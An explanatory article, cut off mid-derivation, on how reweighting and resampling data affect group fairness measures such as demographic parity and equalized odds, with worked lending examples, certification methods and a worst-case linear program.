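# How sensitive group fairness guarantees are to reweighting and resampling of training data

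## What it means to certify a classifier as fair on a dataset

A binary classifier is a rule that assigns a person's record one of two decisions, such as granting or refusing a loan. Group fairness requires these decisions to be alike, on some statistical measure, across groups that differ in sex, ethnicity, age or another protected attribute. Machine learning researchers began studying group fairness seriously in the 2010s, though Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace many of its concepts to work on hiring and test scores that followed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

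A group fairness result for a classifier applies to the particular set of records on which it was checked. If some records are given more weight and others less, the same decisions about the same people can look unequal. *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (Mandal, Deng and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier whose gap between groups was at most 0.02 on one dataset and at least 0.2 after the dataset was reweighted. Judging whether a fairness result will hold therefore starts with knowing exactly what was shown, on which records and with what weights.

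### Rates and criteria

Let $G$ be a person's group, $Y$ the true label (1 for someone who would repay the loan, say, and 0 for someone who would default) and $\hat Y$ the classifier's decision, where 1 is the favourable one. Four rates, computed separately for each group $g$, supply nearly everything else:

- prevalence, the share of the group whose true label is positive: $\pi_g = P(Y=1 \mid G=g)$
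- acceptance rate, the share that gets the favourable decision: $AR_g = P(\hat Y=1 \mid G=g)$
- true positive rate, the share of positives that the classifier accepts: $TPR_g = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, G=g)$
- false positive rate, the share of negatives that it accepts: $FPR_g = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=0, G=g)$

Demographic parity holds when the acceptance rate $AR_g$ is the same in every group $g$, and the demographic parity gap between groups A and B is $|AR_A - AR_B|$. Equalized odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced, requires true positive rates and false positive rates to each be equal across groups. Predictive parity requires favourable predictions to be correct equally often in every group, meaning that $P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, G=g)$ does not depend on $g$.

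Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 500 of whom are positive. A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups accepts 400 positives and 100 negatives in each. It satisfies all three criteria exactly, because the two groups have the same true and false positive rates, the same acceptance rate (500/1,000, or 50%), and the same proportion of favourable predictions that are correct (400/500, or 80%).

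They hold together because the two groups have the same prevalence. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, write out the two identities that connect the rates:

$$AR_g = \pi_g\,TPR_g + (1-\pi_g)\,FPR_g, \qquad P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, G=g) = \frac{\pi_g\,TPR_g}{AR_g}.$$

With $\pi = 0.5$, the left-hand formula gives $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$ and the right-hand one gives $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$, which match the head count. If prevalence differed between groups while the true and false positive rates stayed equal, the acceptance rates would also differ, unless the classifier accepted positives and negatives equally often, which would make it useless.

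That dependence is one reason people disagree about which criterion to use. A classifier that makes no mistakes always satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity whenever prevalences differ between groups, which seems perverse to anyone who trusts the labels. But equalized odds and predictive parity both rely on the labels. If past discrimination distorted who was recorded as positive, both criteria reflect that distortion, whereas demographic parity doesn't use labels.

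Even for a single criterion, a classifier's fairness gap depends on how it is calculated. Suppose the true positive rates differ by 0.10 between groups and the false positive rates are equal. Mandal and colleagues average the two differences, which gives an equalized odds gap of 0.05. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, take the larger difference, which gives 0.10. If the fairness tolerance τ, the largest gap at which a classifier still counts as fair, is 0.05, this classifier passes when the differences are averaged but fails when the larger one is used.

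US employment practice uses the impact ratio, which is a group's acceptance rate divided by the highest acceptance rate of any group, $AR_g / \max_{g'} AR_{g'}$. Under the four-fifths rule in the hiring guidelines of the EEOC (2024), the US regulator of workplace discrimination, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. When few people are accepted, the ratio can be low even though the difference in acceptance rates is small. A classifier that accepts 4% of one group and 2% of another has a difference of only 0.02 but an impact ratio of 0.5.

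The guidelines also say that a larger difference may not count as adverse impact where the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or where special recruiting has made a group's applicants atypical of its normal pool. The recruiting exception in effect concerns reweighting, because a change in who applies can change the ratio even when the selection procedure stays the same. The rule may be withdrawn. In July 2026, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* then reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The plan leaves the disparate impact statute in place.

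### Putting the weights into the formula

All of the rates above count every person once. To let records count unequally, give record $i$ a sample weight $w_i \ge 0$, with the weights summing to 1. Write $h(x_i)$ for the decision on record $i$, either 0 or 1. For two groups, Mandal and colleagues' weighted demographic parity gap is then

$$\mathrm{gap}_w(h) = \left| \frac{\sum_{i \in A} w_i\, h(x_i)}{\sum_{i \in A} w_i} - \frac{\sum_{i \in B} w_i\, h(x_i)}{\sum_{i \in B} w_i} \right|.$$

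Each fraction is a weighted acceptance rate. Setting every weight to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records, gives the unweighted gap. For equalized odds, the sums run over the positives of each group, and then over the negatives.

Dropping or repeating records is a special case. Suppose someone builds a new dataset in which record $i$ appears $c_i$ times: zero if they dropped it, two if they duplicated it. The new dataset has $m = \sum_i c_i$ rows. Now go back to the original records and set $w_i = c_i/m$. The $m$ cancels within each fraction, which leaves

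$$\frac{\sum_{i \in A} c_i\, h(x_i)}{\sum_{i \in A} c_i},$$

and that is the plain, unweighted acceptance rate of group A in the new dataset. The same goes for group B, so the two gaps are identical. Random subsamples, bootstrap samples (drawn with replacement, so that some records appear several times) and oversampling of a small group are therefore all reweightings. Reweighting is the wider notion only because a weight need not be a whole-number multiple of anything; a survey may count one respondent 1.37 times as much as another.

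Suppose we remove 100 rejected negatives from group A in the running example. Their weights fall to 0, and the other 1,900 people get a weight of 1/1,900 each. Group A's acceptance rate is now 500/900, or 55.6%, while group B's is still 50%. The gap has risen from zero to 0.056, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, even though the classifier's decisions haven't changed. Group A's false positive rate has also risen, from 100/500 to 100/400, so equalized odds fails as well. Predictive parity still holds because the classifier had rejected everyone we removed.

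With no limit on the weights, the gap can grow to 1. This happens when all of group A's weight is on one accepted person and all of group B's is on one rejected person. A claim of fairness under reweighting therefore means little unless it specifies how far the weights may move. One simple way to do this is to set a bound ε that keeps every weight between $(1-ε)/n$ and $(1+ε)/n$.

### The benchmark datasets

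Research on these questions relies on a few public datasets. COMPAS, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica, covers criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. It includes each defendant's score from a commercial risk tool and a record of any new offence within two years. Adult is an extract of 1994 US Census Bureau data, used to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Law School follows students who entered US law schools in 1991 and is usually used to predict who passes the bar examination. The American Community Survey is the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey. Researchers use it to build prediction tasks, such as predicting income or employment, for individual states and years.

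### Three things people call a guarantee

Broadly, a fairness certificate is a statement that a classifier's gap is within tolerance on a named dataset or set of distributions. The justification for such statements varies widely.

Certifying a classifier as fair often means that it met a constraint on the training set. The learning algorithm minimises prediction error while keeping the fairness gap on the training records at or below τ. If it succeeds, the guarantee holds for those records by construction but does not cover any others. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) notes that a classifier can overfit a fairness constraint much as it overfits labels, so one should expect slight violations even on new records from the same distribution.

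Measuring the gap on held-out records catches that kind of overfitting. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) reports an example on the Adult dataset. One constrained classifier had far lower violations than an unconstrained one on the training and validation records, but its violation was no lower on the test records. The constraint for Black people was based on 345 positive training examples, 42 positive validation examples and 179 positive test examples. In another experiment, with 16 regional constraints, some based on very few records, violations ranged from 0 to 0.095 in training and from 0.075 to 0.19 in testing. Still, the constrained classifiers lowered test violations in six of the seven experiments, and training and test results were much closer on the larger datasets.

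A held-out measurement has sampling error too, though. A true positive rate of 0.8 estimated from 179 people has a standard error of about 0.03, which is large relative to a tolerance of 0.05. Held-out records also usually come from the same source as the training records, and in that case the measurement gives no direct evidence about a population with a different make-up.

A proven bound over a set of distributions is the most ambitious of the three. It requires defining a set of populations near the observed one and proving that the classifier's worst result on any of them stays below some number. Ehyaei and colleagues do this for the gap itself. Their set is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution reachable from the data by moving probability from record to record, up to a limit on total movement that counts moves more heavily when the records' features are further apart.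 They also work out how large the ball around a finite sample must be for the bound to cover the underlying population with high probability.

The proof's usefulness depends on how relevant the set is. Ehyaei and colleagues assign an infinite cost to changing anyone's group or label, and show that every distribution in the ball therefore has the same group sizes and prevalences as the data. In the running example, removing 100 people changed group A's prevalence from 0.50 to 0.56. No ball of this type contains the resulting dataset, however large the radius, so the certificate would not have covered it.

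Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, offer a certificate that covers nearly the opposite kinds of change. Under what they call sensitive shifting, the proportions of groups and labels may change, but the distribution of features within each combination of group and label stays the same. They consider only nearby distributions in which each label is equally common in every group, arguing that demographic parity and equalized odds can hold together there. If label rates differ greatly between groups in the training data and the permitted distance is small, no such distribution exists and the method issues no certificate.

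Kang and colleagues use "fairness certificate" to mean an upper bound on prediction loss, which bears on the gap only indirectly. They prove that if the error rate is at most some value for every combination of group and label, then the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps on the equal-prevalence distribution are at most that value too. The classifier in the running example errs on 20% of people in every such combination, so the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.2, while the actual gap is 0. The bound is correct, and the gap does reach it in some cases, but reading 0.2 as a measurement of the gap would badly misjudge this classifier.

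### A fixed classifier and a retrained one

Changes to the data can affect how a classifier is trained or how its gap is measured. A learning algorithm trained on records with weights $u$ produces a classifier $h_u$, whose gap measured with weights $w$ is $\mathrm{gap}_w(h_u)$. If only $w$ changes, the classifier and its decisions $h_u(x_i)$ stay fixed, so the new gap can be calculated directly from the weighted formula. Changing $u$ means retraining, which may change the decisions themselves.

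Ehyaei and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, they drew 1,000 records from a dataset, trained a classifier on them and computed its fairness, repeating this 10,000 times. In the other, they trained a single classifier per dataset and recomputed its fairness on repeated draws of 1,000 records. The fairness scores varied widely across the datasets. All of the variation for a fixed classifier comes from which people happened to be in the measurement sample, while some of the variation under retraining comes from real differences in how the classifiers treat people.

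Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, make a similar distinction. Learning theorists call an algorithm stable if replacing a few training records barely changes the function it learns. Taturyan and colleagues instead study how changes in the population affect a fixed function. Their example is a classifier that accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other. As the second group's share of the population grows from zero to 100%, the overall acceptance rate falls from 80% to 40%. This drop of 40 percentage points equals the demographic parity gap. Each group's own acceptance rate stays the same throughout because the classifier is fixed, but retraining it on each new population could change those rates.

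Which of the two cases matters depends on whether the lender will retrain the classifier. A lender that takes a finished model into a new region needs to know about the fixed case. A lender that refits its model every quarter needs to know about retraining, because the refitted model is a different function and last quarter's certificate does not apply to it. The running example covers only the fixed case. Its head counts are enough to calculate the gap under any reweighting of each group's accepted and rejected positives and negatives. They do not include the features or the learning algorithm, so we cannot use them to determine whom a classifier retrained without those 100 people would accept.

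## Working out which changes in the data can break which fairness measure

A lender planning to use a certified classifier on a new population often knows roughly how that population differs. It may have more people from one group, fewer people who repay, or more renters. If the classifier stays fixed, each of these differences amounts to reweighting the data, so the lender can work out its effect by checking which records gain or lose weight and which rates are calculated from those records.

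### More people from one group

A group-proportion shift changes the size of a group but not the mix of people inside it. If group B's share of the data goes from $p$ to $q$, the weight of every record in B changes by the same factor, $q/p$. In the weighted formula for the demographic parity gap, that factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of B's fraction. True positive rates, false positive rates and precision (the share of favourable predictions that are correct) are also fractions computed within one group, so it cancels there too. If group B in the running example doubles to 2,000 people, the classifier accepts 800 of its 1,000 positives and 200 of its 1,000 negatives, and every rate stays the same.

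The overall acceptance rate does change. When group B makes up a share $q$ of the population, it is

$$AR(q) = AR_A + q\,(AR_B - AR_A).$$

This is a straight line in $q$, and the size of its slope is the demographic parity gap, so parity holds exactly when the line is flat. This is why the overall rate fell by exactly the gap in the 80% and 40% example from Taturyan and colleagues. They also prove that the overall true positive rate is linear in the second group's share of the positives, with a slope equal to the gap in true positive rates.

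The slope of acceptance rates plotted against group shares across regions can be read as the gap only if the regions differ in nothing but group shares. Taturyan and colleagues trained classifiers on Californian data and evaluated them in 11 other states with different proportions of White residents. They note that the states do not exactly follow a pure group-proportion shift, so a slope fitted across them would mix the gap with the effects of their other differences.

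Group sizes also matter if the auditor compares each group with the whole population, which is how *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) defines demographic parity. When parity holds exactly, this agrees with the comparison between groups. When it doesn't, the measured difference depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose a classifier accepts 40% of one group and 80% of everyone else. The group's acceptance rate is 20 percentage points below the overall rate if the group makes up half the population, but 36 points below if it makes up a tenth.

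### More or fewer positives

Asiaee and Aryan consider a hospital that trains a model on 2019 data to predict a disease. By 2023 the disease has become much more common in one demographic group. If the distribution of features is unchanged among both the sick and the healthy members of that group, this is a prevalence shift. Reweighting the 2019 data to match the shift multiplies the weight of every positive in the group by $\pi'/\pi$ and the weight of every negative by $(1-\pi')/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the group's old prevalence and $\pi'$ is the new one.

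Suppose prevalence in group B of the running example falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Positives in B now count 0.6 times as much and negatives 1.4 times as much, so the shift fits within a weight bound of ε = 0.4. Group B now has the equivalent of 300 positives and 700 negatives, and the classifier accepts 240 of the positives and 140 of the negatives.

Its true positive rate is still 0.8 and its false positive rate still 0.2, because the true positive rate is computed only from positives, whose weights have all changed by the same factor, and the false positive rate only from negatives. Asiaee and Aryan prove that this holds for any change of prevalence in any group, even if group sizes change at the same time. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds therefore still satisfies it, and one that violates it keeps the same gap.

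Acceptance rates behave differently because they mix positives and negatives in proportion to prevalence. Rearranging the identity for the acceptance rate shows how much prevalence matters:

$$AR_g = FPR_g + \pi_g\,(TPR_g - FPR_g).$$

The slope in $\pi_g$ is 0.6 here, so a 0.2 drop in prevalence lowers group B's acceptance rate by 0.12, from 50% to 38%, while group A's stays at 50%. The demographic parity gap is then 0.12, and the impact ratio is 0.38/0.50, or 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule.

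One can also use the formula to work out in advance how large a shift in prevalence would break each measure. With a fairness tolerance of 0.05, this classifier fails demographic parity once prevalence in B has moved by more than 0.05/0.6, or about 8 percentage points. It fails the four-fifths rule once prevalence in B drops below one third. The better a classifier separates positives from negatives, the steeper the slope, and the more a given shift in prevalence changes the parity gap.

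Predictive parity fails too. Of the 380 people the classifier accepts in group B, 240 are positive, so precision is 0.63 there against 0.80 in group A. Precision doesn't follow a straight line. It is easiest to see how it moves in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}_g}{1-\text{precision}_g} = \frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g} \times \frac{TPR_g}{FPR_g}.$$

For this classifier, precision is 0.90 at a prevalence of 0.7, 0.80 at 0.5, 0.63 at 0.3 and 0.31 at 0.1. The same drop in prevalence lowers precision more when positives are rarer.

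Two published findings seem to contradict the claim that equalized odds survives a change in prevalence. In the first, *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) conclude that equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates, is more sensitive to the balance of positives and negatives than a comparison of accuracies. But they don't study a fixed classifier. They list every possible set of outcomes for 56 records, more than 553 million sets, and study how the spread of fairness values depends on the balance. When a group has only one positive, its true positive rate can only be 0 or 1, so extreme gaps become likely. That is a good reason to distrust a true positive rate based on a handful of people, but it doesn't mean that a given classifier's rate changes with prevalence.

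*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* includes a plot where the false positive rate at a given decision threshold rises steeply with prevalence. The risk scores in the plot are correct for each prevalence. If a disease becomes more common, the same symptoms indicate a higher risk, so the updated scores put more people over the same threshold. Updating the scores therefore changes the classifier, and a hospital that recalibrates its model after a prevalence shift can lose equalized odds, which it would have kept by leaving the model alone.

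### Can demographic parity survive a change of prevalence?

Almost never, according to an impossibility theorem by Asiaee and Aryan. Suppose a classifier satisfies demographic parity at prevalences $(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ and again at $(\pi'_A, \pi'_B)$, at least one of which has changed. Write down the condition $AR_A = AR_B$ for both cases and subtract one from the other. The constant terms drop out, which leaves

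$$(\pi'_A - \pi_A)(TPR_A - FPR_A) = (\pi'_B - \pi_B)(TPR_B - FPR_B).$$

Each side is the change in one group's acceptance rate, so the condition is simply that both rates move by the same amount. This can happen if the classifier is useless in both groups, with equal true and false positive rates. Otherwise, when both slopes and both changes are nonzero, the changes in prevalence must stand in one exact ratio:

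$$\frac{\pi'_A - \pi_A}{\pi'_B - \pi_B} = \frac{TPR_B - FPR_B}{TPR_A - FPR_A}.$$

If the classifier separates positives from negatives half as well in B as in A, then prevalence has to change by twice as many percentage points in B as in A. This ratio depends on the classifier, so there is no reason to expect changes in real populations to match it.

Parity can fail even when prevalence changes by the same proportion in every group, although a remark elsewhere in the same paper gives this as a looser exception. Take group A as before, and let group B have a prevalence of 0.25, a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.35. Both acceptance rates are 50%. Halving both prevalences gives acceptance rates of 35% and 42.5%, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Lowering both prevalences by 10 percentage points instead gives 44% in each group, as the exact condition predicts, because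 the two slopes are both 0.6.

Predictive parity also has an exception. By the odds formula, precision can be equal across groups both before and after the change only if the odds of being positive, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, change by the same factor in both groups. In the running example, the odds fell from 1 to 3/7 in group B and didn't change in group A, so the exception doesn't apply.

### Different people within the group

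The invariance of equalized odds depends on positives and negatives keeping the same features. A within-group mix shift can undo that.

Suppose group B consists of 500 homeowners and 500 renters, and half of each are positive. The classifier accepts all 250 positive homeowners and 100 of the 250 negative ones. Among renters, it accepts 150 of the 250 positives and none of the negatives. In total it accepts 400 of B's 500 positives and 100 of its 500 negatives. These are the same rates as in the running example, so all three criteria hold between groups A and B.

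Now suppose group B has 200 homeowners and 800 renters, with half of each still positive. The classifier accepts 100 positives and 40 negatives among the homeowners, and 240 positives and no negatives among the renters. Group B's true positive rate is 340/500, or 0.68, against 0.80 in group A. Its false positive rate is 40/500, or 0.08, against 0.20. Its acceptance rate is 38% and its precision is 340/380, or 0.89. The groups now differ on every fairness measure, even though prevalence in B is still 0.5 and the classifier treats homeowners and renters exactly as before.

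The acceptance rate is 38%, the same as when prevalence fell to 0.3. Someone who monitors only acceptance rates would see a gap of 0.12 in both cases, even though precision rose in one and fell in the other.

A group's true positive rate is the average of its subgroups' rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the group's positives. A change in the mix of subgroups therefore matters only if the classifier performs differently on them, which is more likely when the categories are broad. For example, Asiaee and Aryan's COMPAS experiments compare White with non-White defendants. In that comparison, a change in the proportions of Black and Hispanic defendants is a within-group mix shift, but for an analyst who measures each ethnicity separately it is a harmless group-proportion shift. A change in which employers contribute to a pooled hiring dataset is also a within-group mix shift.

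*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives an example from pretrial detention, where a positive prediction leads to detention. Suppose prosecutors begin to enforce low-level drug laws, mostly against Black people, and judges release the new defendants because they pose little risk of violence. The number of Black defendants who are detained but would not have reoffended stays the same, while the total number who would not have reoffended grows. The false positive rate for Black defendants therefore falls, so by this measure the courts appear to treat them better, even though the policy has arguably harmed them and the rule for detention is the same. The paper argues more broadly that error rates reflect how risk is distributed within each group at least as much as they reflect the quality of decisions. One can accept this and still ask why the distributions differ, especially where the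 labels record arrests rather than crimes.

The best evidence of how often the mix changes along with prevalence comes from medicine. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*. Sensitivity is the true positive rate and specificity is one minus the false positive rate, and textbooks often treat both as fixed properties of a test. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence quarter, the odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times as high, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. For a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% at low prevalence, these ratios imply about 85% and 65% at high prevalence.

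A likely reason is that specialist clinics see sicker patients than general practices, and severe disease is easier to detect. Such differences can be large. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose ratio of true positive rate to false positive rate was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure. Murad and colleagues compared different studies, some with imperfect reference tests, and did not follow one population over time. But if prevalence rose in one demographic group and the same pattern applied, a false positive rate of 0.20 would rise to about 0.35 in that group alone, and equalized odds would fail badly.

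How far can such a shift move an acceptance rate? *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives bounds for covariate shift, in which people's features change but the chance of a positive label given those features does not. It concludes that demographic parity is potentially most sensitive when a group's acceptance rate is near 50%. One can see why from the weights. Let $v$ be a record's new weight divided by its old one, scaled to average 1 within the group, and let $h$ be the decision. The change in the acceptance rate equals the covariance of $v$ and $h$, so

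$$|AR' - AR| \le \mathrm{sd}(v)\,\sqrt{AR\,(1-AR)}.$$

The square root is largest at $AR = 0.5$. In the example with homeowners and renters, $v$ is 0.4 or 1.6, its standard deviation is 0.6 and the bound is 0.30; the actual change was 0.12. For a group with an acceptance rate of 4%, the same weights give a bound of 0.12. This bound is smaller but is three times the original rate, so reweighting can change the impact ratio more when few people are accepted.

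### When to expect unequal rates in the first place

The examples so far all began with a classifier that treated both groups equally. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) ask when we should expect this. They study ideal models, which output the exact probability of a positive label given the inputs, so any difference between groups can't be due to a small sample or a poor fit.

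Which fairness measure a change in the data can break depends on the causal structure. In lending, features such as income and debt influence whether someone repays. If groups differ in their features but people with the same features repay equally often, a given score from an ideal model corresponds to the same repayment rate in every group. But error rates will generally differ, because one group has more people near the cutoff. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms. If groups differ in how common the disease is, but sick people have the same symptoms in every group and healthy people do too, then any model that ignores group membership has equal true and false positive rates across groups.

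That second result is the only one in Pfohl and colleagues' analysis that guarantees equalized odds, and it no longer holds if the model uses group membership as an input. Such a model predicts better because it accounts for the disease being more common in one group, but it then flags people from that group on weaker symptoms. In the remaining settings they consider, where people with the same features have different outcomes depending on their group or the disease presents differently across groups, even ideal models generally have unequal error rates.

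They propose using reweighting to diagnose why a model is less accurate for a group B than for the whole population. The analyst weights each person in the population in proportion to the probability that someone with their features belongs to B, which gives the weighted population the same distribution of features as B. If its accuracy then matches B's, the difference in features accounts for the gap. If not, something else contributes to it. The analyst can also match on the model's score or the label instead of the features. Matching on the label tests whether a difference in prevalence accounts for the gap.

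Pfohl and colleagues applied this to Californian records from the American Community Survey, comparing racial and ethnic groups. In predicting whether income exceeded 50,000 dollars, features accounted for much of the difference in performance between groups. They generally did not for public health insurance coverage, where adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group. The income result suggests that performance gaps in that task would change if the mix of jobs, education or hours within a group changed. For insurance coverage, knowing how those features changed would not be enough to forecast the gaps.

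A very inaccurate model can pass this check, because a model that ignores group membership makes the same errors on people with the same features, whatever their group. The check also reveals little when features identify group membership almost perfectly, because there are then hardly any comparable people in other groups.

If selection into the data depends only on the label and the group, a score from an ideal model can correspond to the same probability of a positive label for every group in the data but to different probabilities in the full population. This selection is a prevalence shift, because it doesn't change the distribution of features among the positives or negatives in each group. A fixed classifier therefore has the same equalized odds gap in the data as in the full population. That may not hold if selection also depends on the features, as when a lender sees repayment outcomes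 only for the people it lent to.

### Shifts and measures side by side

The table assumes a fixed classifier. The numbers come from the running example, in which group A does not change and all gaps start at zero.

| Change in the population | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-proportion shift | Gap stays the same | Gap stays the same | Gap stays the same |
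| Prevalence shift (B falls from 0.5 to 0.3) | Drifts unless both acceptance rates move equally; gap 0.12 | Gap stays the same | Drifts unless the odds of being positive change by the same factor in both groups; 0.63 against 0.80 |
| Within-group mix shift (B goes from 50% to 80% renters) | Can fail; gap 0.12 | Can fail; both rates differ by 0.12 | Can fail; 0.89 against 0.80 |

### Correcting the thresholds without new labels

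A lender that must satisfy demographic parity can expect to violate it when prevalence changes, and may have to wait years to learn who in the new population repays. Asiaee and Aryan propose a correction, TAP-GPPS, that needs only the features and group membership of people in the new population. It works on a model that outputs probabilities and sets a separate acceptance threshold for each group.

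1. Train a model on the old, labelled data and calibrate it, so that among people with a score of 0.7, about 70% are positive. Record each group's prevalence.
2. Estimate each group's new prevalence from the unlabelled data. One option, black-box shift estimation, solves the acceptance-rate formula for prevalence: $\pi_g = (AR_g - FPR_g)/(TPR_g - FPR_g)$. For group B after its prevalence fell, that gives $(0.38-0.20)/0.60 = 0.3$, which is correct.
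3. Adjust the scores. The odds implied by each score change by the same factor as the group's odds of being positive. When prevalence goes from 0.5 to 0.3 that factor is 3/7, so a score of 0.7 becomes 0.5.
4. For a range of target acceptance rates, find the threshold in each group that accepts that share of the new, unlabelled people.
5. Among the target rates that keep the estimated gap within tolerance, choose the one with the lowest estimated error. The estimate combines the old true and false positive rates with the new prevalences.

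Asiaee and Aryan tested the method on synthetic data in which the prevalences of two groups changed from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3. Without correction, the demographic parity gap was 0.106. TAP-GPPS reduced it to 0.020, and accuracy fell from 82.7% to about 81%. On versions of the Adult dataset that they resampled to change prevalence, the gap fell from 0.189 to 0.013 under a moderate shift, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. When the groups' prevalences moved closer together, the gap fell from 0.149 to 0.004 and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. In the synthetic experiments, about 500 unlabelled people per group were enough to bring the gap below 0.05.

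The thresholds produce most of the improvement. A simpler method that skips steps 2 and 3 and sets thresholds on the original scores to equalize the groups' acceptance rates reached a gap of 0.023 on the synthetic data. The difference from the full method's 0.020 is far smaller than the variation between runs. This is expected because adjusting the scores never changes the order of people within a group, so accepting the top 40% of group B selects the same people with or without the adjustment. The adjustment matters only for choosing the target rate and estimating error.

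On the synthetic data, the correction also widened the equalized odds gap, which Asiaee and Aryan compute by adding the differences in true and false positive rates, from 0.029 to about 0.15. The gap in precision rose from 0.144 to about 0.23. A lender whose certificate concerned equalized odds would therefore lose it by applying TAP-GPPS, though it would have kept it without the correction. With separate thresholds, the lender also accepts some people and rejects others with the same estimated chance of repaying, which *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes as a strong objection to enforcing parity in this way.

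Asiaee and Aryan assume that the lender knows everyone's group, and that the features of positives and negatives in each group have not changed. They created the synthetic and Adult shifts so that the second assumption held, but group B's change from homeowners to renters violates it. The acceptance rate in that case is also 38%, so step 2 again returns a prevalence of 0.3, but the true figure is 0.5. Step 3 then lowers scores that may have been correct already, and step 5 evaluates each target rate with true and false positive rates that no longer apply.

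Demographic parity would still hold after this mistake, because step 4 sets the thresholds using acceptance rates the lender can observe directly. So a small gap after the correction is not evidence that the assumption was right. To check the assumption, the lender needs some labels from the new population. Among 100 randomly chosen members of group B, it should find about 30 positives if prevalence has fallen and about 50 if the group has more renters.

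## Finding the reweighting that makes a classifier look least fair

A lender that knows how a new population differs from the old one can calculate the effect on a fixed classifier directly. Often, it knows only that its data are somewhat unrepresentative, but not in which direction. It can then search all the reweightings within a stated limit for the one that produces the largest fairness gap. If that gap is within tolerance, the classifier passes for every reweighting in the set. If not, the lender can inspect the weights that produced it.

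### The COMPAS demonstration

Mandal and colleagues motivate this kind of search with an example on COMPAS. They took a classifier trained with optimized pre-processing, which transforms the training data to reduce disparities before an ordinary learning algorithm fits a model. The classifier's demographic parity gap was at most 0.02 when every training record counted equally. When they reweighted the records and kept the classifier's decisions fixed, the gap rose to at least 0.2.

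The features gave little sign of the change. Taken one at a time, they had almost the same distributions before and after the reweighting.

This can happen when changes in the two groups cancel out. Suppose that in the running example, with 1,000 people in each group, the accepted half of each group is exactly the people who have savings. If we weight group A's savers by 1.2 and its other members by 0.8, and do the reverse in group B, savers make up 60% of A and 40% of B, so the parity gap is 0.2. But savers still make up 50% of the whole dataset, so a chart of savings for the whole dataset would not change.

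Charts of each feature, drawn separately for each group, would reveal this reweighting, but they might not reveal others if the classifier relies on combinations of features. Suppose it accepts people who have exactly one of two traits, and all four combinations are equally common within a group. Giving all the accepted people the same extra weight leaves each trait at 50% within the group, so the charts would look the same.

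The introduction to the paper by Mandal and colleagues wrongly describes demographic parity as a difference in accuracy between groups. The paper's formula compares acceptance rates. Two conference reviewers objected to the same description beside the formula, and the published version corrects it there but not in the introduction. The two measures can behave very differently. In the running example, the classifier is right about 400 of the 500 people it accepts in each group and 400 of the 500 it rejects, so the reweighting of savers leaves accuracy at 80% in both groups while the parity gap goes from 0 to 0.2.

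### The linear program

A linear program is a problem of maximising a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. Standard software solves such problems quickly, even with thousands of variables. Here the variables are the sample weights $w_i$. Let $s_g$ be group $g$'s share of the records. To find the weights that most favour group A over group B, Mandal and colleagues solve

$$\max_w \;\; \frac{1}{s_A}\sum_{i \in A} w_i\,h(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{s_B}\sum_{i \in B} w_i\,h(x_i)$$

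subject to

$$\sum_{i \in g} w_i = s_g \;\text{ for each group } g, \qquad \frac{1-ε}{n} \le w_i \le \frac{1+ε}{n} \;\text{ for each record } i.$$

The objective is the difference between the two weighted acceptance rates. The first constraint keeps each group's total weight at its original value, and the second enforces the weight bound. Solving the program again with A and B swapped and taking the larger answer gives the worst-case gap.

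Fixing the group totals makes the program linear. If they could vary, each acceptance rate would be a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the weights. This harder case arises in Mandal and colleagues' method for training robust classifiers. They handle it by trying a grid of possible group totals and solving one linear program for each.

### Solving it by hand

For yes/no decisions, one can solve the program by hand. The solution below follows in a few steps from the constraints in Mandal and colleagues' paper, though the paper does not include it.

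Write each weight as $w_i = (1+\delta_i)/n$, where $\delta_i$ lies between $-ε$ and $ε$. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the unweighted acceptance rates, and let $n_A$ be the number of people in group A. Because the group's total weight is fixed, its $\delta_i$ must sum to zero, and its weighted acceptance rate is

$$p_A + \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{\text{accepted in } A}\delta_i.$$

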